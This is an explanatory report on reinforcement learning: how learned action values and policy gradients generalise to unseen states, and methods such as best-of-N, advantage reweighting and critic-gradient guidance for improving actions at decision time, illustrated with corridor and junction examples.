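# How far learned action values generalise to unseen states, and when using them at decision time helps

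## States, policies and action values

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which agents learn how to act from the rewards that follow their actions. An agent can learn a policy, which gives a probability to each action in each situation, or an action-value function, which estimates the total reward that will follow each action. Many agents learn both, usually as neural networks, which return an output for any input, including situations that never came up in training. This report covers how good the estimated action values are in those situations, and when an agent does better by using them at decision time than by following its policy.

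### A robot in a corridor

A robot is in a corridor of three cells, with an exit to the left of cell 1 and a charging dock to the right of cell 3. A run ends when the robot reaches either. The *state* is the information the robot uses to choose an action, here its cell number. Its *actions* are a step left and a step right. The *reward* is a number the environment gives after every step, 1 for reaching the dock and 0 otherwise. The *return* is the sum of all rewards from now on, where each extra step of delay multiplies a reward by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, works through a similar corridor with γ = 0.9. A robot that walks straight to the dock then has a return of 1 from cell 3, 0.9 from cell 2 and 0.81 from cell 1.

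The *state value* V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. V(s) is therefore the average of the Q values in s, weighted by the policy's action probabilities. The *advantage* of an action is its Q value minus V(s).

All of these numbers depend on the policy. The table compares a robot that flips a fair coin in every cell with one that behaves optimally after its first step.

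| Cell and action | Q if the robot then flips coins | Q if the robot then acts optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 1, left | 0 | 0 |
| 1, right | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 2, left | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 2, right | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3, left | 0.34 | 0.81 |
| 3, right | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the coin-flipping robot, cell 2 has a state value of about 0.38, so the advantage is roughly 0.22 for a step right and −0.22 for a step left. The *greedy action*, the one with the highest value, is a step right in every cell and both columns. A robot that has only moved by coin flip could therefore learn to walk straight to the dock.

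In general, if an agent knows the exact values of some policy and acts greedily on them in every state, its new policy is at least as good as the old one, but it may not be optimal. Suppose the exit on the left gives a reward of 0.6. Under the coin-flipping policy, a step right from cell 1 is now worth about 0.54, because the robot may well wander back, so the greedy choice is to leave by the exit. The optimal choice is still to go right, which is worth 0.81 under the optimal policy. The values of the policy that collected the data can therefore rank two actions in the opposite order from the optimal values.

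### How an agent learns action values

An agent rarely knows its environment well enough to calculate such a table. It has to learn from transitions, each of which records a state s, an action a, the reward r and the next state s′. Temporal-difference learning begins with arbitrary estimates and, after each transition, moves the estimate for the pair (s, a) towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next:

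Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here a′ is an action in the next state, and the step size η sets how far the estimate moves. In Murphy's corridor every estimate starts at zero, and each update moves the estimate all the way to its target. On the first run the robot wanders until it steps from cell 3 onto the dock, which raises the estimate for that step to 1. On the second run the step from cell 2 to cell 3 brings no reward, but the target is now 0.9 × 1, so the estimate for cell 2 becomes 0.9. On the third run the estimate for cell 1 becomes 0.81. The reward affects earlier estimates one step at a time, because each update uses the estimate for the next cell. Errors spread the same way, so if the estimate for cell 3 were too high, those for cells 2 and 1 would be too high as well.

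The choice of a′ determines which policy's values the agent learns. If a′ is the action the agent takes next, the method is SARSA (after the sequence s, a, r, s′, a′), and the estimates approach the values of the policy the agent is following. If a′ is the action with the highest current estimate, the method is Q-learning, and the estimates approach the optimal values even when the transitions come from a poor policy. Q-learning is guaranteed to converge if the estimates are stored in a table, the step size shrinks suitably and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, but it may diverge with neural networks.

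Researchers use both kinds of value with logged data. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) uses SARSA to fit the values of the data-collecting policy and implicit Q-learning (IQL) to approximate the optimal values. IQL replaces the maximum over all actions with an asymmetric regression that favours the better actions in the data, so it never needs estimates for actions missing from the data.

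### Actors, critics and the source of the data

The robot needs no separate policy when it has only two actions, because it can compare their values and take the action with the higher one. An arm with several motors that each accept a continuous range of commands cannot list its actions, so finding the one with the highest value becomes an optimisation problem at every step. This is one reason to learn a policy as well. *Actor-critic* methods train an actor, which is the policy, alongside a critic, which in this report is the action-value function Q. The critic learns the values of the current actor by temporal-difference updates, and the actor then shifts probability towards actions that have a positive advantage according to the critic. *Policy extraction* is any method of turning a learned action-value function into behaviour.

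*Behaviour cloning* uses supervised learning to train a policy that imitates the actions in a dataset, without learning values. It works well when the demonstrations are good, but it cannot distinguish good actions in the data from bad ones.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three ways to obtain training data. In classic online learning, the agent acts, learns from what happened and acts again with its latest policy. In off-policy learning, it also reuses experience from its earlier policies while still collecting more. In *offline* learning, it receives a fixed dataset collected by some other policy and doesn't interact with the environment until training is over. Offline learning is attractive where trial and error is dangerous or expensive, as in medicine or driving.

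An online agent that overrates an action will try it, see the disappointing result and lower its estimate, but an agent trained offline also lacks this way of correcting its errors. It could avoid the problem by copying the policy that collected the data, and *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that offline learning does collapse into imitation when that policy was already optimal for the task. Otherwise, the agent has to behave differently from the data to improve on them, so it will visit different states. The usual response is conservatism, the pessimistic treatment of actions outside the dataset. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as the field's dominant design principle and traces it to the assumption that the agent will be deployed with a fixed policy and no chance to correct its errors.

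### Three kinds of unseen state

An "unseen state" is a state absent from the training data, but some unseen states are much more difficult than others. The easier and harder cases can be told apart if the corridor robot has a camera and its state is an image.

The mildest kind of unseen state is a fresh draw from the training distribution. For example, an engineer might set aside a tenth of the logged images before training and check the robot's choices on them afterwards. These exact images were not used in training, but the same policy produced them in the same building. This is generalisation in the usual supervised-learning sense, and it can be measured directly on held-out data.

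The agent can also reach unseen states because its own behaviour drifts from the data. The robot turns slightly too early, ends up at an odd angle to the wall, and sees a view that no careful driver ever recorded. Levine and colleagues give a bound on the number of mistakes this can cause, even for a cloned policy whose training labels were all optimal. Suppose the policy errs on a fraction ε of states like those in the data, over a run of H steps. Each step brings a small chance of leaving those states, after which the policy may err at every remaining step, so the best possible bound grows as H²ε. If the policy can instead train on correct labels for the states that it visits itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For a run of 100 steps and an error rate of 1 per cent, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one, leaving aside a constant. These are worst cases, and a robot that can recover from a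 bad angle will do better.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe two causes besides drift that can take an agent outside its data within a single environment, in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression* (OOD stands for "out of distribution"). Even an agent that imitates the data faithfully can start in an unusual position by chance, and outside disturbances such as wind or a person's shove can push it into unfamiliar states. Typical offline algorithms do not train the policy in any of these states, so its behaviour there is uncontrolled and can take the agent even further from the data.

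Finally, the state may belong to a new level or task, as when the robot moves to another building. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) covers this case, with the added condition that the agent gets no training in the new surroundings. Its standard example is Procgen, a suite of video games whose levels a program generates from a numerical seed. An agent trains on 200 levels of a game and then plays levels from the full range. Even perfect behaviour can lead to unseen states, because the level itself is new. The difficulty varies a good deal, because the new levels may come from the same generator as the old ones or from a different one, for example if a test changes the colours or the camera angle.

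A critic may do well on held-out images but fail after a wrong turn, or cope with wrong turns but fail in another building. A finding that "values generalise" therefore means little unless we know which kind of unseen state was tested. Generalisation also depends heavily on *coverage*, which is how well the training data include the states and actions that the agent will meet or consider. For example, data from a driver who sometimes made mistakes and recovered would include unusual angles that are missing from a careful driver's data.

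### Unseen actions in familiar states

Much of the offline literature is about actions that are missing from the data in states that the data contain, rather than about unseen states. The robot has logged cell 2 a thousand times but has never turned left there. It may have turned left often in other cells, but the combination of cell 2 and turning left is still missing from the data.

Such gaps cause errors during training. The temporal-difference target includes Q(s′, a′), and if a′ comes from the policy being trained, it may be an action that nobody tried in s′. The critic's estimate for it is then a guess. Some guesses are too high, and a policy trained to maximise value will select those actions. The inflated estimate enters the target for the preceding state, and the error spreads backwards along the corridor. This upward error, which arises when an agent takes the maximum of noisy estimates,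 is called *overestimation*. In offline training the agent never tries the action, so it never observes the lower return that would correct the estimate.

Levine and colleagues point out that standard training never evaluates the policy or the critic in a state outside the dataset. Unseen states, unlike unseen actions, therefore do not affect training and cause harm only when the agent is deployed. Mao and colleagues accordingly use the term "out-of-distribution action" only for actions in states within the dataset. They also argue that research has examined unseen states far less than unseen actions.

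The two problems make each other worse. *Dual Alignment Maximin Optimization for Offline Model-based RL* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the link with a choice of three roads. The data-collecting policy usually takes the top road, occasionally the bottom one and never the middle. An agent that cannot evaluate the middle road may sometimes take it and reach states about which it has learned nothing. Keeping the agent to familiar actions prevents this, but it can still end up in unfamiliar states through chance, a shove or a new building.

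### Policy or critic?

A table has no learned preferred action or value for an unseen state. Networks extrapolate instead, but the policy and the critic do so from the same experience, and it is not obvious why one should do it better than the other. Kong, Wu and Zhang (2024) argue for the critic in *Generalizable Policy Improvement via Reinforcement Sampling*. They say that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy's parameters to raise its expected return, refine behaviour in the states the agent has sampled but falter elsewhere. An action-value function that generalises could improve the choice in the agent's current state. That would be *decision-time improvement*, which means using computation in the current state to choose a better action than the trained policy alone would choose.

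The argument for choosing actions by their estimated values assumes that the estimates are accurate, which is doubtful in an unseen state. The agent has tried none of the actions there, so when it searches for the highest value it is comparing guesses, and it tends to pick the action whose value is most overestimated. Following the policy avoids that search, but the policy wasn't trained in that state either and may choose badly.

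The critic's values don't have to be accurate in every respect, because only the order of the actions affects the robot's choice. Adding 5 to both values in cell 2, for example, would leave the choice unchanged. The smaller the gap between the two values, the more easily an error can reverse their order. In the table's column of optimal values, the gap in cell 2 is only 0.17, because a robot that acts well afterwards loses just two steps by a wrong move. In the column for the coin-flipping policy, the gap is 0.45. An error of 0.2 in the estimate for a step left would send a robot using the optimal values the wrong way, while a robot using the coin-flipping policy's values would still move towards the dock.

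## Why policy gradients can leave unseen states undecided

Kong, Wu and Zhang's complaint about policy gradients comes down to one factor in a formula, the policy gradient theorem. The theorem gives the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the expected return fastest. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, write it as follows for a policy π that starts every run in state s₀:

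∇V(s₀) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · Q(s, a) ]

The term ∇ log π(a|s) is the change in the parameters that makes action a more likely in state s, and Q(s, a) sets how strongly to push that way. E is an average over the actions the policy takes and the states it visits. A state's weight in this average is d(s), the share of its time that the policy spends there, with later visits discounted:

d(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(the policy is in s at step t)

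The simplest case is a policy stored as a table, with one parameter θ(s, a) for each action in each state. A softmax turns the parameters into probabilities: π(a|s) is exp θ(s, a) divided by the sum of the same expression over all actions in s. The gradient for a single parameter is then

d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s, a) / (1 − γ)

where A is the advantage. The factors multiply, so a large advantage has no effect in a state that the policy never visits.

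### A fork with two rooms

Suppose the corridor robot now starts every run at a fork with a room on each side. Each room has a dock and an exit. The left dock gives a reward of 0.6, the right dock gives 1 and the exits give nothing. At first the robot turns left 99 times in 100, and in either room it is equally likely to choose the dock or the exit. With γ = 0.9, the gradients for the "dock" parameters are as follows.

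| Room and situation | d(s) | π(dock) | Advantage of dock | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, coin flip | 0.0891 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.134 |
| Right, coin flip | 0.0009 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.002 |
| Right, door locked during training | 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Left, robot docks once in 100 visits | 0.0891 | 0.01 | 0.59 | 0.005 |

Docking has a larger advantage in the right room than in the left, but its update there is about 60 times smaller. If the door is locked, there is no update. The last row shows the same effect for a rarely chosen action. Its advantage is twice that in the first row, but its update is 25 times smaller.

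The gradient for the locked room is correctly zero. Nothing the robot might do in there can change its return from the fork, so docking and leaving score equally under the training objective. But if someone later unlocks the door, or puts the robot down in the right room, it will still choose between docking and leaving with equal probability.

The weighting can also reinforce itself. While the robot chooses by coin flip in the right room, arriving there is worth 0.5. Once it has mostly learned to dock in the left room, arriving there is worth nearly 0.6, so the update at the fork makes right turns even rarer. This slows learning in the right room further. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2021) proves when a tabular policy escapes this, assuming exact action values. For every state, the sum over all updates of d(s) times the step size must grow without limit. If visits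 to some state die out too quickly, there are rewards for which the policy never becomes optimal. In the fork example, they die out slowly enough that the robot eventually finds the better dock. Most practical algorithms leave the discounting out of d(s), and the same condition applies to them.

Laroche and Tachet des Combes replace d(s) with a weighting that the designer chooses. Their agent trains a second policy only to explore, and updates the first policy partly on the states that the second one finds. Kong and colleagues keep only the sign of the gradient, which removes the weighting. Both methods need action values for states that the agent's policy seldom visits.

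### Where training runs start

An engineer can also change d(s) by starting training runs in different places. Agarwal and colleagues measure how well the starting states suit the task with a *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

max over s of d\*(s) / μ(s)

Here μ(s) is the probability that a training run starts in s, and d\*(s) is the share of discounted time that an optimal policy spends in s when it starts from the states used to evaluate the agent. In the fork, that share is 9 per cent for the right room. If one training run in 1,000 starts there, the ratio for that room is 90. If one run in ten does, the ratio is 0.9, and the maximum occurs at some other state. If none does, the coefficient is infinite.

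For a policy stored directly as a table of probabilities, Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent comes within ε of the optimal return after a number of updates proportional to the square of the mismatch coefficient, divided by ε². More starts in the right room could therefore cut the bound several thousandfold. An agent may perform better from one set of starting states if it trains from another, because training needs to reach the states that good behaviour leads to. An engineer who doesn't know which states those are can start training runs from states chosen uniformly at random. *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that the mismatch coefficient is then at most the number of states. But that number is enormous for a robot with a camera, and most real systems can't be started in any state an engineer chooses.

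Without such coverage, a tiny gradient may mean that the policy is nearly optimal or that it hardly ever reaches the reward. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each, where only the far end gives a reward and the policy picks the correct action less than a quarter of the time. With H = 600, their bounds put the gradient below 10⁻⁷¹ and the return at least 75 below the optimum, where the maximum possible return is at most 601. The gradients are exact, so sampling noise doesn't cause the problem.

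*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) has a related result for language models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such as a check on the final answer to a maths problem. Under simplifying assumptions, once a problem needs more than a critical number of steps, the gradient is exponentially small in the number of steps, even when an attempt happens to earn the reward.

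The natural policy gradient is a policy-based method without this weakness. It rescales each update by the inverse of a matrix that measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. For a softmax table, this rescaling cancels d(s), and Agarwal and colleagues' bound on the number of updates no longer contains the mismatch coefficient. But their proof assumes the agent knows the exact advantages in every state it could reach, including those it almost never visits.

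### What a neural network changes

A network uses the same weights in every state, so an update that makes docking more likely in the left room can also change what the robot does in the right room. For a small step, the change in the network's output in an unseen state is roughly proportional to the inner product of the output's gradient in that state and its gradient in the visited state. If the network represents the two states similarly, this product is large and the update also makes docking more likely in the unseen state.

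What a policy learns in the states it visits may or may not help in an unseen state. Suppose a robot trains only in the left room, where the dock has a green light and stands on the left. It may learn to drive towards green lights or to turn left. If the right room is a mirror image, driving towards the green light takes the robot to the dock, but turning left takes it to the exit. Both habits earn the same reward in training, so the architecture, the initial weights and the order of the updates determine which one it learns.

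These side effects can be large. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) found that in typical agents that learn action values for Atari games, a handful of updates changes the greedy action in a large fraction of states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (2024) describes how an update to a policy or value network also changes its outputs for states outside the batch used for that update. Those states may well appear elsewhere in the training data, where a later update can repair the damage, but no later update is aimed at a state that training never reaches.

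### A case simple enough for proofs

Razin, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control*, work out what policy gradients do from unseen starting states within a single environment. The state x is a list of D numbers, such as positions and speeds. The policy, which control engineers call a controller, chooses the action u = Kx, where K is a matrix that training has to find. The system then moves to

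x′ = Ax + Bu = (A + BK)x

The controller is trained to minimise the sum of the squared lengths of the state vectors over a run of H steps. Standard versions of the problem also penalise large actions, which can leave only one optimal controller. Razin and colleagues drop that penalty and let the controller push the state in any direction, so an optimal controller sends the state to zero in one step. Training begins with K = 0 and follows the exact gradient computed on a few starting states.

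Suppose D = 2 and the only training start is (1, 0). A controller is optimal from that start exactly when A + BK sends (1, 0) to zero, which fixes the first column of K. The second column only multiplies the second coordinate, which starts at zero and stays there, so its values do not affect the training cost. Infinitely many controllers therefore achieve the lowest possible training cost, but from the start (0, 1) their performance ranges from optimal to very poor. The same happens in higher dimensions whenever the training starts do not span the whole space.

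Razin and colleagues measure extrapolation by testing the controller from starting states at right angles to all those used in training. They record the average squared length of the state after one step, which would ideally be zero, and the excess cost over the whole run. They divide each measure by the corresponding score of a baseline controller that is optimal on the training starts and does nothing in the remaining directions. A result of 1 means no extrapolation and 0 means perfect extrapolation.

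Their first result is negative. Suppose the system stays where it is unless the controller acts (A and B are both the identity matrix). Every training run from (1, 0) then stays on the first axis, so the gradient never changes the second column of K, and the controller does nothing from (0, 1) however long it trains. More generally, in any linear system of this kind, the controller's output is exactly zero in a state at right angles to every state visited in training.

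The outcome changes if the system swaps the two coordinates at each step, because an uncontrolled run from (1, 0) then passes through (0, 1). With H = 2 and the step size from the paper, one update makes the controller optimal for the training start. The same controller sends (0, 1) to (0.5, 0), so the squared length after one step is 0.25, against 1 for the baseline. For a system that cycles through D coordinates, both measures are at most 4(D − 1)²/(H + D)² when H is a multiple of D. This bound is 0.04 with two coordinates and eight steps, and it approaches zero as the runs get longer. With certain other cost weights, extrapolation is perfect even for runs of finite length.

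In this constructed system, no training run starts at (0, 1), but the first one passes through it, so the gradient improves the controller there as it does in any visited state. The positive result is therefore consistent with the gradient weighting states by how often they are visited. It differs from ordinary linear regression, where gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest weights. Here the smallest optimal K is the baseline that does nothing in new directions, and policy gradient finds a better controller because its early, imperfect runs reach states beyond the starting ones.

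The third result is about systems with a random matrix A, in which a long enough run almost always passes through every direction. Razin and colleagues prove that a single update gives some extrapolation on average, but the guaranteed amount is tiny. For D = H = 5, the guaranteed improvement is about 15 parts in a trillion at the largest step size the theorem allows. Extrapolation was far stronger in their simulations at that size. Over 20 runs, it was substantial though imperfect in both the cycling and the random systems, and absent in the system that stays put.

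### A pendulum and a quadcopter

Razin and colleagues then trained small neural networks on two simulated non-linear systems. The first was a pendulum that the network had to balance upright, at an angle of 3.14 radians. They trained it from two starts, at 2.64 and 3.64 radians. From five unseen starts, including one hanging straight down, the pendulum finished between 3.10 and 3.18 radians. They also deliberately trained another network to do well on the training starts and badly on the others. It balanced the pendulum from both training starts but left it hanging down after all five unseen starts, so doing well on the training starts did not determine how a network would behave from other starts.

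The second system was a quadcopter that had to hover at a height of 1 metre. Training used seven starts at heights between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, and the test used five at 0.5 metres. Razin and colleagues' table of final states shows mixed results for the quadcopter, although they describe the extrapolation in both systems as near-perfect. After one simulated second, three of the five flights were within 4 centimetres of the target height and a fourth was 12 centimetres below it. The fifth was at 0.5 metres, tilted and falling at about 3 metres per second. In a further test from 0.25 metres, all five flights were descending at 1.4 to 3.1 metres per second when the run ended.

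Razin and colleagues explain the successes by the fact that both systems fall under untrained controllers, so early training runs pass through low positions like those in the test. This explanation fits a further experiment less well. After training on starts no more than 0.5 metres away, the quadcopter also reached roughly the right height from starts up to 1.25 metres to one side, though in several of these flights it was still moving fast at the end. Falling doesn't carry a quadcopter sideways, so the network must have carried its behaviour over from other states. Razin and colleagues say that a theory for such systems would first need a better measure of exploration. Later experiments test more directly whether wider exploration improves generalisation.

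### A critic trained on the same data

The policy gradient theorem shows that policy gradients can leave the policy undecided in unseen states, but it does not by itself show that learned action values would do better there. A critic would have no data from the locked room either.

A critic does have an advantage in states that the agent has visited but now avoids. Q-learning can replay one stored visit to the right dock any number of times, even if the current policy rarely turns right. Unseen states are a different problem because the agent has no stored visits to replay.

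A missing state can even make the critic's estimates wrong for states in the data. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two states and no rewards, so every true value is zero. The dataset holds one transition, from the first state to the second. With γ = 0.9, a critic that assigns 9 to the first state and 10 to the second satisfies the temporal-difference equation exactly, since 9 = 0 + 0.9 × 10. So does any other pair of values in that ratio. The error can't be detected from the dataset, because it has no transition out of the second state.

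Generalisation to a different distribution is impossible without assumptions about the task, as Arjovsky (2019) points out in *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*. Sometimes a strong assumption is justified. *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems* (2026) considers a learner that watches an expert and infers what the expert is optimising, in a linear system with quadratic costs. Every explanation that fits the observations correctly predicts the expert's next action at any state on the line through two observed states, the plane through three, and so on. Elsewhere, the error grows at most in proportion to the distance from that line or plane. But *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that if a test task is too unlike the training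 task, no learning algorithm can generalise to it.

There is also a reason to expect the policy to generalise better than the critic. *Learning General Policies with Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) notes that a policy is often easier to express than a value function with the same features. In the original corridor, with no reward at the exit, the optimal policy is to step right in every cell. A policy network that has learned this has nothing more to learn for a corridor of ten cells, while a critic has to produce a new pair of action values for each cell and get at least their order right.

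## Ways to improve an action at the moment of choice

Even if a critic gives good estimates in a state its agent has never seen, the agent has to use them to choose an action. Researchers have developed at least seven ways to do this, from a single comparison of values to a search through hundreds of simulated futures.

One example can illustrate all of these methods. The corridor robot reaches a junction where it can steer left, go straight on or steer right. If it follows its usual policy afterwards, these actions have values 1, 2 and 0. The policy assigns them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the state value is 1.2 and the advantages are −0.2, 0.8 and −1.2. We assume for now that the critic has learned all three action values exactly.

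### The greedy action and best-of-N

The simplest method is to take the greedy action, the one with the highest Q(s, a). The robot goes straight on, which is worth 2. This requires one evaluation of the critic per action. The method doesn't use the policy, so it can choose actions far from those the policy would take.

In *best-of-N*, the agent draws N actions from its policy, evaluates each with the critic and takes the one with the highest value. With two draws, the robot goes straight on unless both draws miss that action, so the probability is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. It steers right only if both draws are a right turn, which happens 1 per cent of the time, and it steers left in the remaining 48 per cent. The choice is worth 1.50 on average. Four draws raise this to 1.76 and eight to 1.94. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give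 the general formula for the probability of choosing action a, provided no two actions have the same value:

P(a) = F(a)ᴺ − F⁻(a)ᴺ

F(a) is the probability that a single draw's value is no higher than a's, and F⁻(a) is the probability that the draw's value is strictly lower.

Best-of-N stays near the policy because it can only return an action that the policy has produced. Its chance of finding a rare action therefore depends on the action's probability and the number of draws (*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, 2026). An action that the policy picks once in 1,000 times appears among four draws only 0.4 per cent of the time.

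The usual measure of distance between two policies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π′(a|s)/π(a|s)) over the actions of the new policy π′. Beirami and colleagues proved that the divergence of best-of-N is at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which many papers on language models took to be its exact value. At the junction, this formula gives 0.64 for four draws, while the true divergence is 0.49. With more draws, the formula grows without limit, but the true divergence levels off at 1.20, its value when the robot always goes straight on.

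A small N also limits the damage from a poor critic. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tested best-of-N on a simulated robot that opens a drawer, using a scorer trained on only 500 comparisons between actions. The candidate it ranked highest out of 16 earned a return of 530, against 755 for a single candidate chosen without the scorer. When the scorer was trained on 2,000 comparisons, selection helped at every N.

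Choosing among N candidate actions requires N draws from the policy and N evaluations of the critic. The waiting time can grow more slowly than N if the hardware processes several candidates in parallel.

### Reweighting the policy's probabilities

Kong, Wu and Zhang call their method *reinforcement sampling*. The agent computes the policy's probabilities in its current state, multiplies each by a factor that depends on the action's advantage, rescales them to add up to 1 and draws an action from the result. The first version uses an exponential factor:

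π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(ηA(s, a) / (1 − γ))

This is a natural policy gradient step of size η for a tabular softmax policy, so it needs only the policy and the advantages in the current state, not d(s). Kong and colleagues apply it to a neural network by treating the outputs before the softmax as the entries of a table.

The strength of the adjustment is η/(1 − γ). At strength 1, the factors for left, straight on and right are 0.82, 2.23 and 0.30. The new probabilities are 0.41, 0.56 and 0.03, and the expected value is 1.54. At strength 0 the robot follows its original policy, and as the strength grows it gets closer to always taking the greedy action. No other policy at the same KL divergence from the original has a higher expected value.

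The second version keeps only the sign of the advantage:

π′(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) · exp(η · sign A(s, a))

Under the sign rule with η = 1, the robot multiplies the probability of going straight on by 2.72, divides the other two probabilities by 2.72, and then rescales all three. The choice is then worth 1.73. At these settings the sign rule moves much further from the original policy, so this result doesn't show that it is better.

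| Method | Left | Straight on | Right | Expected value | KL divergence from the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 0 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 1.50 | 0.14 |
| Exponential, strength 1 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 1.54 | 0.16 |
| Sign rule, η = 1 | 0.21 | 0.76 | 0.03 | 1.73 | 0.45 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.00 | 1.76 | 0.49 |
| Greedy action | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.20 |

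The methods also depend on different properties of the critic's values. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a choice from a finite set of candidates depends only on the order of their values. Doubling all the critic's values would not change the greedy action or the best-of-N choice, but exponential reweighting at strength 1 would act as if the strength were 2. Doubling would not affect the sign rule either, but that rule depends on whether each action's value is above the state's average as well as on the order. If a left turn were worth 1.9 instead of 1, it would still rank second, but its value would now be above the average, so the rule would raise its probability instead of lowering it.

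If the uncertainty of each advantage is known, an agent can reweight actions more cautiously. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (Oren, Vadocz and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule that multiplies each advantage by τ²/(τ² + σ²) before reweighting, where σ² is the variance of the advantage's error and τ² is the variance the designer expects among true advantages. If σ² equals τ² for going straight on and the other advantages are certain, the exponent for going straight on falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the value of the robot's choice falls from 1.54 to 1.43.

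Reweighting requires one run of the policy and one critic evaluation per action. Like the exact greedy choice, it works only when there are few enough actions to evaluate them all.

### Following the critic's gradient

If actions are continuous, the critic's gradient shows which small change to an action would raise its estimated value fastest. Park and colleagues use this in *on-the-fly policy extraction* (OPEX). The agent draws an action from its policy and then adjusts it:

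a ← a + β∇ₐQ(s, a)

The critic stays frozen, and β sets how far the action moves. The adjustment takes one extra line of code, and each decision requires one additional forward and backward pass through the critic.

To apply this at the junction, suppose the robot can steer by any amount a from −1 (left) through 0 (straight on) to 1 (right). The curve Q(a) = 2 − 0.5a − 1.5a² passes through all three of the original values and peaks slightly left of centre, at a = −0.17. Its slope at −1 is 2.5, so a step with β = 0.1 moves a left turn to −0.75 and raises its value from 1 to 1.53. Adjusting each of the three usual actions in this way raises the robot's average value from 1.20 to 1.63, or to 2.01 with β = 0.4. But with β = 0.8, the left turn becomes a full right turn and its value falls to 0, so a step can be too long even when the critic is exact.

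Only the starting action and the size of β keep the adjusted action close to the policy, so it may be an action that the policy would never produce. This is useful for a robot arm with many motors, because the gradient gives a direction for every motor at once, while best-of-N has to find a good combination of commands by chance.

### Guiding a flow policy while it builds an action

Many recent robot policies compute an action over several steps. A *flow policy* starts from random noise and gradually turns it into an action, a process called denoising. To train one by behaviour cloning, engineers mix recorded actions with noise and train the network to predict the velocity that leads from the noise to the action. Such a policy can represent several distinct good actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side.

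Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use the critic at every step of this process. Their method, Q-Guided Flow (QGF), leaves both networks unchanged. It begins with a random a₀ at time t = 0 and repeats four operations until t = 1, where δ is the length of a time step:

1. Compute the policy's velocity v for the unfinished action aₜ.
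2. Estimate the finished action by following that velocity all the way to the end: â = aₜ + (1 − t)v.
3. Compute the critic's gradient at the estimate: g = ∇Q(s, â).
4. Take a small step in the combined direction: aₜ₊δ = aₜ + δ(v + wg).

Suppose the robot's random starting number is 0.2. At this point a well-trained flow policy can only predict the average of its usual actions, which is −0.5, so v is −0.7. The critic's slope at −0.5 is +1, which pushes the action to the right. With w = 1 and ten steps, the unfinished action moves to 0.23 instead of 0.13. By the tenth step, guidance has changed the final action from a full left turn to about −0.05, which is almost straight ahead and worth about 2.02.

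The critic's slope at the unfinished action would be misleading. At 0.2 the slope is −1.1, which pushes the action further left, although the policy is already on its way to a left turn. Zhou and colleagues found the same bias in a one-dimensional example where they knew the value function exactly. A learned critic adds another error because it has trained only on finished actions. Unfinished actions may lie far outside its training data and may not even be valid commands.

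A more exact method would run all the remaining steps and trace the gradient back through them. This takes a lot of computation, and Zhou and colleagues found that slight changes in the noise could greatly change the gradient's direction. QGF also leaves out a factor that the chain rule would require, the effect of a change in the unfinished action on the estimated finished one. Including it made the gradient less stable.

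The weight w determines how closely the robot keeps to its cloned policy. QGF's target distribution is π(a|s) · exp(wQ(s, a)), which after rescaling is the same as exponential reweighting at strength w. QGF only approximates this target, so it can produce actions the policy never takes, such as −0.05 from a policy that uses only −1, 0 and 1, which exact reweighting and best-of-N cannot do.

*QPILOTS* (2026) presents a similar method that also takes the gradient at an estimate of the finished action. It rescales the gradient to the length of the policy's own velocity, so a steep critic gradient cannot outweigh that velocity. It averages several critics and subtracts a penalty where they disagree. A second version draws possible finished actions from an additional network, because a single estimate can fall between two groups of good actions, as the estimate of −0.5 at the junction falls between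 left and straight on.

QGF adds one critic gradient to each denoising step, while best-of-N repeats the entire denoising process for every candidate. Zhou and colleagues say best-of-N takes orders of magnitude more computation. The difference in waiting time may be smaller on parallel hardware.

### Updating the policy during a run

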